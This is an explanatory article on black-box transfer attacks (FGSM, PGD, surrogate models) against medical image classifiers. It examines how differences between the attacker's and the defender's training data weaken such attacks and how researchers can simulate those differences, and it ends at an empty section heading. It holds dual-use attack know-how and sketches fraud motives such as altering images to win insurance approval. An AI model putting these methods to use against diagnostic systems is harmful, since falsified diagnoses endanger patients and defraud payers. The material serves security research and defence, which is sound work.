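# How differences between attacker and defender training data affect adversarial attacks on medical image classifiers

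## Attacks through a substitute model, and the data the attacker lacks

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a diagnosis. Nearly all are now deep neural networks. A developer sets the network's weights, its millions of adjustable numbers, by training it on images that doctors have labelled. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced its approval of the first such program that may diagnose without a clinician's input (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, 2018).

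Their paper is about adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to make a classifier change its answer. The alteration can be so slight that a doctor notices nothing. Radiologists still take the problem seriously. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) reviews the risks to disease classification, lesion outlining and automatic report writing.

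The most direct attack requires a copy of the classifier. An attacker without one can train a substitute, called the surrogate model, use it to compute a harmful change to an image, and send the changed image to the real system, called the target model. The attack transfers if it also succeeds on the target. Training a surrogate requires data, and the hospital or company behind the target may never release its own. The attacker must then use data from other patients, often from other scanners and labeled by other doctors. How much these differences weaken the attack matters to any defender who relies on private data for protection.

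### How a small change flips a diagnosis

For an image $x$ and $K$ possible diagnoses, the network computes one raw score $z_k(x)$ per diagnosis. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write out the last step, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j(x))}$$

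The classifier's answer, $h(x)$, is the diagnosis with the largest probability. The usual measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 if the network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99, and about 3 if the probability is 0.05.

Kansal, Krishna and colleagues explain in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* (2022) that an attack keeps the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on fixed images. To keep the change invisible, the attacker limits how much any pixel can change. This limit is called the perturbation size, $\epsilon$. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Curl, Ampomah and colleagues tested limits from 2/255, which they call near-imperceptible, to 32/255, which is plainly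 visible.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(h(x), y)\right)$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial example, and the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ measures, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function reduces each value to +1 or −1, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the full $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss.

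Treating the loss as roughly linear close to $x$ shows why such a faint pattern works. A change $\delta$ then raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. If each $\delta_i$ must stay between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the loss rises most when $\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_i)$, and the increase is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that sum has 50,176 terms, all of which push the loss up. With random noise of the same size, the effects of individual pixels would mostly cancel out.

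The linear picture holds only near the starting point, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(h(x^{t-1}), y)\right)\right)$$

In this formula, $x^t$ is the image after step $t$ and $\alpha$ is the step size, which is smaller than $\epsilon$. If a pixel differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to the limit. PGD starts from the original image plus random noise within the same limit. Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 steps with $\epsilon = 0.02$ against three classifiers of their own, for eye disease, collapsed lung and skin cancer, and the accuracy of all three fell to zero.

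### Attacking a model from outside

Both formulas require the gradient, which depends on the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats white-box attacks mainly as worst-case tests of a system and black-box attacks as the practical ones.

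Black-box attackers can submit many trial images and estimate the gradient from the answers, which recent methods do with fewer than a thousand queries, according to NIST. They can instead rely on transfer and send no trial images; *Defense That Attacks* (2025) includes zero queries in its definition of the setting. This second approach suits a target that outsiders cannot test. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, call it the "no-box" attack and found few medical studies of it.

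Finlayson and colleagues argue that the motives for attacking medical classifiers are mostly financial. An insurer might pay for skin surgery only if a classifier confirms the diagnosis, and a dishonest dermatologist could alter the images to get that confirmation. A drug company could slightly alter the scans that a regulator's software uses to judge whether tumours have shrunk. Insurers also have a motive, since fewer positive retinal images mean fewer operations to pay for. Swapping in another patient's image would be simpler, but software could catch the swap because retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often distinctive enough to identify a patient. A faint perturbation preserves those identifying features.

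These were hypothetical cases in 2018. NIST's account of such attacks outside the laboratory covers face recognition, phishing detection and malware, but no medical cases. The fraud itself does happen, though. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than three thousand unnecessary procedures.

A transfer attack on, say, a chest X-ray classifier would run as follows.

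1. The attacker collects labelled chest X-rays, most likely from a public research collection.
2. On these the attacker trains a surrogate for the same diagnosis. The usual recipe starts from a standard network that has already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and continues the training on the X-rays.
3. The attacker takes the X-ray to be falsified and runs FGSM or PGD on it, with the surrogate's gradient in place of the target's.
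4. The altered X-ray goes to the target. If the target's answer is now wrong, the attack has transferred.

In the second step, an attacker may well get the architecture right. Finlayson and colleagues point out that nearly all the successful published medical systems of the time were built from the same small set of pretrained networks, and that developers tend to publish which one they used. The training data are harder to obtain.

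### Three sets of data and four kinds of difference

The attack involves three sets of images: the attacker's training data, the defender's training data, and the images under attack. The images under attack normally come from the defender's scanners, because those produce the images the target classifies. (The dermatologist who photographs his own patients for an insurer's classifier is an exception.) A mismatch between the attacker's and defender's data can therefore hurt the attacker in two ways. The surrogate was trained on different data than the target, and the attacker has to use it to compute gradients for images that may look unlike any it was trained on.

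According to NIST, security research commonly assumes that attackers with partial knowledge have data distributed identically to the training data. This assumption is easier to accept for everyday photographs than for medical images, which are scarcer. Dong and colleagues attribute the scarcity to privacy, the rarity of some conditions and the cost of acquiring the data.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) categorizes the ways in which two medical datasets can differ. It considers a classifier that meets unfamiliar patients after its release, but most of its scheme also applies to an attacker and a defender. Here $P_A(x, y)$ is the distribution of the attacker's images $x$ and labels $y$, and $P_D(x, y)$ is the defender's.

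With a **sampling difference**, $P_A(x, y) = P_D(x, y)$ and only the patients differ. For example, if a hospital randomly splits its X-ray archive by patient and the attacker obtains one half, both halves have the same scanners, radiologists and mix of diseases, but classifiers trained on each half learn from different images. Castro and colleagues note that purely random selection introduces no bias, but they suspect it is rare in practice.

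**Image shift**, also called covariate shift, means that the distribution of images differs, $P_A(x) \neq P_D(x)$, while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Castro and colleagues give the example of brain scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research machine versus the conventional 1.5-tesla machines of ordinary clinics. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) names different scanner manufacturers and imaging protocols as a common cause. A change in the patients can also cause image shift, since older brains look different from younger ones.

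Under **annotation shift**, $P_A(y \mid x) \neq P_D(y \mid x)$, meaning that the same image would get a different label in the other dataset. For example, diabetic eye disease is graded by severity, and Finlayson and colleagues counted grade 2 or worse as positive. A team that also counted grade 1 as positive would give grade 1 photographs the opposite label. The differences can be less systematic when senior radiologists label one dataset and trainees label the other. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), which uses the machine-learning term "concept shift", ranks this as the most severe form of shift.

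**Class-balance shift** means that the share of diseased cases differs between the attacker's and defender's data, so $P_A(y) \neq P_D(y)$. A screening programme, for example, sees mostly healthy people, unlike a specialist clinic.

The last two are easy to confuse because a change in class balance alters $P(y \mid x)$, as annotation shift does. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient with that shadow has an 80% probability of having it. In a screening programme where one in ten has the disease, Bayes' rule gives 31%. The labelling rules and the appearance of each class, $P(x \mid y)$, are the same in both places, so two doctors with the same film and test results would assign the same label. Under annotation shift, they would assign different labels because their labelling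 rules differ.

Two hospitals will often differ in several of these ways at once, but it is useful to separate the differences because they require different remedies. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a method that copes with differences between scanners will fail when the share of diseased patients has changed. The most important distinction is between the sampling difference and the three shifts. An experiment that splits one archive at random tests an attacker who has different patients from the same population, and its result may not hold for an attacker who has another hospital's data.

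### Measuring the damage

Accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right, is the simplest measure. Two others come up constantly.

The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of diseased images a classifier catches against the share of healthy ones it wrongly flags, as the threshold for calling an image diseased varies. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy image in which the diseased image has the higher score. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that healthy images usually score higher than diseased ones, which an effective attack can cause by lowering the scores of diseased images and raising those of healthy ones.

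Finlayson and colleagues also ran their PGD attack as a transfer attack, from an independently trained surrogate with the same architecture as the target:

| Target model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUC, clean | AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0.01% | 0.910 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | 94.9% | 15.1% | 0.937 | 0.014 |
| Skin photographs | 87.6% | 37.9% | 0.858 | 0.071 |

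The row for skin shows why one measure is not enough. The classifier still labels 37.9% of images correctly, but its AUC of 0.071 means that the attack has almost completely reversed its ranking. For example, if the attack raises a harmless mole's score from 0.05 to 0.4 and lowers a melanoma's to 0.1, the mole is still classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5 but now ranks above the melanoma.

The attack success rate is the percentage of images that the target misclassifies after the attack, counting only those it classified correctly before. Curl and colleagues and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, instead count every image the target misclassifies after the attack. By their definition, a classifier with 87% accuracy would show a 13% attack success rate even if the images were unaltered. Published rates can therefore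 be compared only if they use the same definition.

Attack success rates also need to be reported with the perturbation size, because otherwise readers cannot tell how much the attacker had to change the image. Curl and colleagues argue this at length. Their argument holds, but their own rates are a poor guide to medical systems because they used networks trained on ImageNet without adapting them to the medical tasks.

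### Transfer loses strength even when the data match

A shortfall in transfer need not come from the attacker's data, as a 2022 experiment on COVID-19 shows. Kansal and colleagues used VGG-19, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, as the surrogate and trained it to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and no disease. Their target was COVID-Net, a network with a different architecture, built for this task. Both networks were trained on the same public collection, CovidX.

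The surrogate classified 91% of clean images correctly, and FGSM cut this to 8%. The same altered images reduced the target's accuracy only from 87% to 64%. These figures give a range for the attack success rate, not an exact value. Of every 100 X-rays, the target classified 87 correctly before the attack and 64 after it, so at least 23 of the 87 flipped, or 26%. If the target also happened to classify all 13 of its original mistakes correctly after the attack, 36 of the 87 would have flipped, or 41%. The success rate on the surrogate was at least 91%.

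So the attack lost most of its effect in transfer, even though the surrogate and target shared a dataset. The proportions of that data may have differed slightly, because Kansal and colleagues had only 1,600 COVID-19 images and made altered copies to bring the number up to 4,000. The most likely cause of the loss is the difference in architecture. Finlayson and colleagues kept the architecture the same, and their attack retained much more of its effect. They used a single training and test split for each image collection, so their surrogates and targets presumably shared training images too. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two teams also differed in their tasks, networks and perturbation sizes. But it does mean that the right baseline for measuring the effect of mismatched data is a transfer attack from a surrogate whose data match the target's, rather than a white-box attack.

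PGD did slightly less damage to COVID-Net than FGSM, leaving it at 67%. Kansal and colleagues had expected the opposite, because PGD is the stronger attack in theory. They attribute the result to the computed noise exploiting weaknesses of the surrogate that another model may not share. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for everyday photographs. With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images and a VGG-16 on 54.6%. The iterative version, a close relative of PGD, fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but the VGG-16 on only 36.5%, because its many small steps had fitted the perturbation too closely to the surrogate.

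Newer attacks transfer better between architectures, so the COVID-19 figures are out of date. In the same benchmark, with perturbations limited to 16/255, iterative FGSM succeeded only 7.5% of the time against a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from the surrogate's. A newer method called OPS, which computes the perturbation over many randomly varied versions of the surrogate and the image, succeeded 90.6% of the time against that transformer and 98.8% against the VGG-16. On photographs, at least, a difference in architecture no longer gives an undefended model much protection.

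## Why different training data weakens an attack

A transfer attack uses the surrogate's gradient in place of the target's, so it works only to the extent that the two gradients agree. Training data affect this agreement because they shape the function a network computes from the pixels, and that function determines the gradient, even if the networks' weights differ completely. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains that if two networks compute the same function, any change to the image harms both equally, however differently they represent the image internally.

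### From gradient agreement to a wrong diagnosis

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the link between gradients and transfer. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at the image, and $\hat{g}$ the gradient of the surrogate's. FGSM, the one-step attack, changes pixel $i$ by $\epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\hat{g}_i)$ when the attacker runs it on the surrogate. If the target's loss is roughly linear close to the image, it rises by

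$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \sum_i g_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat{g}_i)$$

The sum is the dot product of the target's gradient with the signs of the surrogate's. A pixel adds $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the loss if the two signs agree and subtracts the same amount if they disagree. In a white-box attack all the signs agree, and the loss rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Dividing the one by the other gives the fraction of the white-box effect that gets through:

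$$R = \frac{\sum_i g_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat{g}_i)}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

$R$ is 1 if every sign agrees and close to 0 if the surrogate's signs are random. If it is negative, the attack makes the target more confident in the right answer. (For perturbations with a limit on their total length instead of on each pixel, Demontis and colleagues show that the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.)

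Suppose a target uses only four pixels. It multiplies them by the weights (3, 2, 1, −1), adds the results and a constant, and classifies the image as diseased if the total is above zero. A diseased image scores 0.10, so the target classifies it correctly with a margin of 0.10. The attacker may change each pixel by $\epsilon = 0.02$. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight in the surrogate and brightens every pixel with a negative one.

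| Pixel | Target's weight | Change in score, surrogate signs (+, +, +, −) | Change in score, surrogate signs (+, +, −, +) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Total | | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Score after the attack | | −0.04 (healthy) | 0.04 (still diseased) |

The attack flips the diagnosis when it uses the surrogate with matching signs, but fails with the other one. The second surrogate has the wrong sign for only the two least important pixels, but $R$ still drops to 3/7 because the sign function changes every pixel by the same amount, however small its weight. With this surrogate, the attack would need a larger perturbation to succeed, with $\epsilon$ just above 0.033 instead of 0.014.

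An attack's success depends as much on the margin, which is the distance between the image's score and the decision threshold, as on how closely the surrogate's gradient matches the target's. Both surrogates would have succeeded on an image that scored 0.05 instead of 0.10. The size of the target's gradient also matters, and it does not depend on the attacker. A target whose output changes little when the pixels change is harder to fool with any surrogate.

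### Why the gradients agree at all

Two networks trained separately usually end up with related gradients, although they don't have to. Researchers have offered three main explanations for this, which are compatible but lead to different expectations about an attacker whose training data differs from the defender's.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained several kinds of classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured how far an image had to move in a given direction to cross each classifier's decision boundary, the surface at which its answer changes. For most pairs of classifiers, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. For a pair of neural networks, the surrogate's boundary in an adversarial direction was on average 1.64 units from the image, and the gap between the two boundaries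 was 0.32 units. The attack could move the image by 5 units, more than enough to cross both.

They also counted the perpendicular directions in which an attack succeeds. A simple network had about 44 on average, of which about 25 also fooled a second network. For convolutional networks, the type that most medical classifiers use, about 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only 2 of those transferred. Some directions also work better than others. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), which studied single networks rather than transfer, found that the boundary gets farther away with each dimension added to the search, especially over the first few.

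On this account, a mismatch in training data widens the gap between the two models' decision boundaries, and the attacker can make up for it with a larger perturbation.

Demontis and colleagues put more weight on the surrogate's complexity. They trained targets on 5,900 handwritten eights and nines and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, which is a pure sampling difference. Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced attacks that transferred better. On average the simpler surrogates did best, meaning those with a stronger penalty on large weights, and they transferred about as well with only a fifth of the surrogate data. The explanation is that a complex model's loss varies more from one training sample to the next. Demontis and colleagues measure this as the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given image across training sets $D$ from the same population:

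$$V = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\hat{\ell}^{\,2}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\hat{\ell}\,\right]^2$$

If $V$ is large, much of what the attacker exploits comes from chance features of the attacker's own sample. A mismatch should then hurt complex surrogates most, and a smoother surrogate should recover some of the loss. Newer work on much larger networks supports using smoother surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks*, attacks from ordinary surrogates reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets to 32.9%, while attacks from surrogates that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) reduced it to 13.2%. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but also makes its gradients less similar to the target's, so a small amount helps the attack but a large amount weakens it.

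The third explanation concerns the features the networks learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image, $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y f(x+\delta)] > 0$. Features that are useful but not robust are real patterns in the data that a faint perturbation can reverse. Because these patterns are in the data, networks trained on different samples from one population will tend to learn the same ones, and an attack that reverses them will transfer between the networks.

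Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, until a network assigned it to a particular wrong class. They then relabelled it as that class, so to a person every picture in the new collection had the wrong label. A new network trained on this collection still classified 43.7% of unaltered test photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%. It can only have learned this from the fragile features in the perturbations, because the visible content of each picture did not match its label. They also trained five architectures on such a collection. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often the original network's adversarial examples fooled networks of that architecture trained on ordinary photographs.

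Under this explanation, an attacker can train a surrogate model on other patients from the same population, because their data contain the same fragile features. If the data come from another hospital, the attack can exploit only the features that both datasets share. A larger perturbation or a smoother surrogate cannot add features that the surrogate had no chance to learn.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested how far shared features account for adversarial examples. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and checked the effect on four copies that differed only in their random starting weights. With perturbations of 1/255, 64% of the successful examples changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect. Shared features therefore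 explain adversarial examples well at the perturbation sizes common in transfer experiments. The faintest perturbations mostly exploit quirks of a single network, so they would transfer badly even to a target with identical training data.

### Tracing each difference through the mechanism

Differences in training data clearly weaken attacks on medical image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) found that attacks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides were considerably weaker when the attacker's and defender's models were developed on different data, and weaker still when the architectures also differed. How different data weakens attacks is less certain. Most measurements of gradients come from images of digits and everyday photographs, so much of the explanation that follows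 is inference.

When the attacker's and defender's data are different samples from the same population, both networks learn from the same underlying features, but sampling adds noise to what each one learns. Where the target's gradient is small, a little noise is enough to flip the sign of the surrogate's gradient, as at pixels 3 and 4 in the example. Demontis and colleagues measured this kind of variation directly, though only in small models. Some noise remains even when both networks train on the same data. In speech recognition, *TransferBreaker* (2026) attacked a model trained to resist transfer, using a surrogate trained on the same recordings with a different random seed. The attack still fell 8 to 9 percentage points short of a white-box attack in word error rate.

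An image shift can add a systematic error. Suppose the attacker's scanner produces sharp images in which a disease shows up as a fine texture, while the defender's scanner blurs that texture away. The surrogate will then rely on a feature that the target cannot use. In the example, the surrogate might have learned the correct weights of 1 and −1 for pixels 3 and 4 from the shape of the lesion, and further weights of −2 and 2 from the texture. The totals, −1 and 1, have the wrong signs, which is why the attack failed. If the texture lay only on pixels that the target ignores, it would not weaken the attack, because changing those pixels does not reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

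That example is hypothetical, but Tramèr and colleagues built a similar case. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell threes from sevens, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Then they added an artificial mark to two central pixels. The mark identified the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic classifier could use it. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but the perturbation that fooled one did not fool the other. This difference came from the type of classifier, since both had the same data. A texture that only one scanner records could similarly stop attacks from transferring between two networks.

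Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of shifted training data on its own. They trained the targets on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and altered only the surrogate's training data. Cutout blanks out part of each image and leaves the label alone. Label smoothing does the reverse: it leaves the images alone and moves some of the probability from the correct label to the other classes. Mixup blends pairs of images together with their labels. All of these lowered the similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients, generally more as the alteration got stronger. These are the PGD success rates against a ResNet-50:

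| Surrogate's training data | Success at 4/255 | Success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 54.3% | 92.8% |
| Cutout, mild | 51.5% | 93.0% |
| Cutout, strong | 37.7% | 84.7% |
| Mixup, mild | 34.7% | 76.6% |
| Mixup, strong | 18.5% | 49.9% |
| Label smoothing, mild | 33.4% | 59.9% |
| Label smoothing, strong | 32.8% | 65.3% |

The larger perturbation makes up for much of the damage from cutout, as the boundary account predicts. With strong cutout, the attack has 69% of the unaltered surrogate's success at 4/255 and 91% at 16/255. The larger perturbation helps much less with mild label smoothing, where the figure rises only from 62% to 65%. Some of the recovery may not be transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a perturbation of 16/255 can degrade an image enough to cause errors in many models, whether or not they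 share a weakness, and recommends 4/255 as the main test.

Image shift also means that the attacker must compute gradients on images unlike those the surrogate was trained on. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) provides some evidence that this weakens an attack, from programs that detect faked faces. Even when the target itself served as the surrogate, PGD succeeded on 99.6% of images from the collection used in training but on only 65.1% of images from another collection. The parallel with medical imaging is imperfect because the target had not been trained on the second collection either, whereas a hospital's classifier would have been trained on images from its own scanners.

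Annotation shift moves the decision boundary, and how much that matters depends on the direction. In the earlier example of diabetic eye disease, the attacker's team counts grade 1 as diseased and the defender's team does not. Both networks learn to give more severe signs a higher score, so their gradients may still be similar. But on a grade 1 photograph, an attacker who relies on the wrong label will push the score down towards "healthy", which is already the target's prediction. An attack on a healthy photograph may also fail if it stops as soon as the surrogate's prediction changes, because the surrogate switches to "diseased" at a lower severity than the target does. Using the full $\epsilon$ avoids that problem.

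If the two labelling teams look for different signs of disease, the models' decision boundaries differ in orientation as well as position, so their gradients point in different directions. This probably weakens the attack more than a difference in position alone, but that is an inference. Label smoothing, which changes only the labels, can cut transfer by more than a third. It is only a rough analogue, because it softens every label rather than favouring one doctor's rules over another's.

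Class-balance shift should do the least harm to the gradients. For a classifier that has learned the true probabilities, Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of disease into two parts:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{diseased} \mid x)}{P(\text{healthy} \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{diseased})}{P(x \mid \text{healthy})} + \log \frac{P(\text{diseased})}{P(\text{healthy})}$$

Only the first part depends on the image. If the share of diseased patients falls from one half to one in ten, the second part falls by $\log 9$, or about 2.2, for every image. The gradient of the log-odds and the ranking of the images stay the same, but the margins change, which makes diseased images easier to attack and healthy images harder. Suppose that training on fewer diseased patients lowers every score in the four-pixel example by 0.05. The diseased image now scores 0.05, so even the poor surrogate, which can lower the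 score by 0.06, can flip it. A healthy image that used to score −0.10 now scores −0.15, so even the good surrogate, which can raise it by 0.14, fails.

Real networks only approximate this ideal. A surrogate trained on few diseased patients may also learn the signs of disease poorly, which would degrade its gradients.

### Where the linear picture breaks down

The formula uses the slope of the loss at the original image, whereas PGD recalculates the surrogate's slope as it changes the image. Its early steps tend to exploit patterns that both networks have learned, but later steps follow local variations in the loss that only the surrogate has. This overfitting to the surrogate is probably why PGD did slightly less damage than FGSM to the COVID-19 classifier.

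An attack that overfits to its surrogate is also tied to the surrogate's training data. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a complex surrogate whose loss has a narrow peak. An attack that climbs the peak can fail even against the same type of classifier trained on a different sample, because that classifier's peak is somewhere else. A long attack therefore probably suffers more from a data mismatch than a short one, but a single step is not necessarily best. In the experiments of Serrano and colleagues, four-step PGD beat single-step FGSM in every setting, including 65.1% to 48.4% on the unfamiliar images.

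The number of steps matters less for attacks designed to transfer. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that repeated FGSM transferred worse as the steps increased, and that momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, only partly fixed this. But in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the average success against six commercial models rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then was 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. With 100 image pairs per model, the differences between 300, 400 and 500 steps could easily be noise.

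Gradient agreement at the starting image is also a poor predictor of attack success. *FlyHack* (2026) compared models of the fruit fly's visual system with ordinary convolutional networks. At a fixed perturbation size, half of the attacks between convolutional networks of the same size succeeded, although their gradients had an average cosine of −0.08, which would suggest no transfer. The fly models had an average cosine of 0.14, and 61% of attacks between them succeeded. When each perturbation was only just large enough to fool its own surrogate, the convolutional networks had the higher success rate, at 29% compared with 15% for the fly models. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used broader measures of similarity and found that their correlation with transfer was neither strong nor consistent.

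*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine of only about 0.006 between the gradients of different ImageNet networks. Attacks computed on four of these networks at once still succeeded 72.6% of the time against other networks, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. This may be partly because white-box attacks need only very small perturbations. If a change of 0.1/255 in the ideal direction would flip an image, a surrogate with an $R$ of 0.02 could flip it with a change of 5/255. A mismatch that removes most of the agreement between gradients can therefore still leave a dangerous attack if the perturbation limit is large.

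Attackers can also use more surrogates so that they depend less on any one. Yang and colleagues raised the success rate from 72.6% to 93.2% by using twenty networks instead of four. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a theoretical reason, linking the loss in transfer to the discrepancy between the surrogates and the target, and recommends surrogates that differ in both architecture and training method. Adding networks trained on the same mismatched data would average out the quirks of each network, but presumably not a texture that all of them had learned from the same scanner.

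An attacker can also target the network's intermediate layers instead of its final answer. Wang and colleagues report that features in these layers have more in common across architectures. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues tried this in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) with surrogates and targets that differed in both training data and label sets. In some cases, their attack was ten times as likely as earlier transfer methods to produce the specific wrong answer they had chosen. An experiment that tests only FGSM or PGD may therefore overstate how much a data mismatch protects the defender.

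## How a mismatch is simulated and its effect measured

Researchers can rarely attack a real hospital's classifier, so they simulate both the attacker and the defender. They divide the images they have between the two, train a network for each, and use the attacker's network to create adversarial images that they test on the defender's. A careless division can produce a large loss of transfer unrelated to differences between populations, or hide a loss that those differences do cause.

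### One target, three surrogates

Suppose a researcher has images from two hospitals, and the defender's classifier belongs to the first. The general procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the defender's hospital by patient into two training sets of equal size and a set of test images. Draw a third training set of the same size from the other hospital.
2. Train the target on one of the defender's two training sets.
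3. Train three surrogates with the same architecture and the same settings. The same-patient surrogate learns from the target's own training images, the same-population surrogate from the defender's other training set, and the other-population surrogate from the second hospital.
4. Attack the test images through each surrogate, with the same method and the same perturbation size.
5. Send all the altered images to the target and compare the damage. Then repeat everything with new random seeds and new divisions of the patients.

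If the same-population surrogate does less damage than the same-patient one, the gap measures the effect of the sampling difference. Only the further drop, from the same-population surrogate to the other-population one, measures the effect of the distribution mismatch. Leaving out the same-population surrogate merges the two effects, so the drop attributed to the second hospital includes the part that any new patients would have caused.

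Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, studied the sampling difference in finer steps, using everyday photographs and pictures of clothing. They trained each network on half of a collection, so that the surrogate and target could share 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their images while both training sets stayed the same size. They also varied how many classes the networks shared. Attack success correlated strongly with the proportion of shared images on two collections of photographs with 100 classes (0.81 and 0.82). The correlation was weaker for clothing (0.32) and negative for the ten-class CIFAR-10 (−0.43).

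The differing classes caused part of this irregularity. When Richards and colleagues hid random classes from the surrogate during the attack, so that it could not rely on any one class, success rose steadily with the share of images common to both training sets. A medical classifier that only separates diseased from healthy would not have this problem. The study's perturbation limit of 0.3, or about 77/255, also allows changes far too visible for a medical attack, so its design is more useful here than its numerical results.

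### Producing one difference at a time

Because two hospitals usually differ in several ways at once, researchers who want to study one difference construct it inside a single collection.

Researchers can simulate image shift by dividing images by scanner. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) does this for several kinds of scan. For example, it divides kidney CT scans from one medical centre in Minnesota into those from Siemens machines and those from all others. The same division works for lung CT. It isolates the scanner's effect better than comparing two hospitals does, but not perfectly, since a centre may use its newer machine for different patients.

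An experiment can also vary the size of the shift. In PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, 40% of the images come from one scanner and 60% from another, and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* creates weaker and stronger shifts by changing that proportion. A transfer experiment could change the mix of scanners in the surrogate's training set in the same way. If attacks weaken steadily as the surrogate trains on a larger share of images from a scanner other than the defender's, that is stronger evidence that the scanner is the cause than if they are weaker only at one extreme.

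Simulating annotation shift requires two sets of labels for the same images. Text-mining software extracted the original labels for a large American X-ray collection from radiology reports, and radiologists have since relabelled part of the collection for signs of pneumonia. A surrogate trained on the software's labels and a target trained on the radiologists' labels for the same images would differ only in annotation. Class balance is the easiest difference to simulate, because the researcher only has to leave out some diseased or healthy cases.

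### Swapping two data groups

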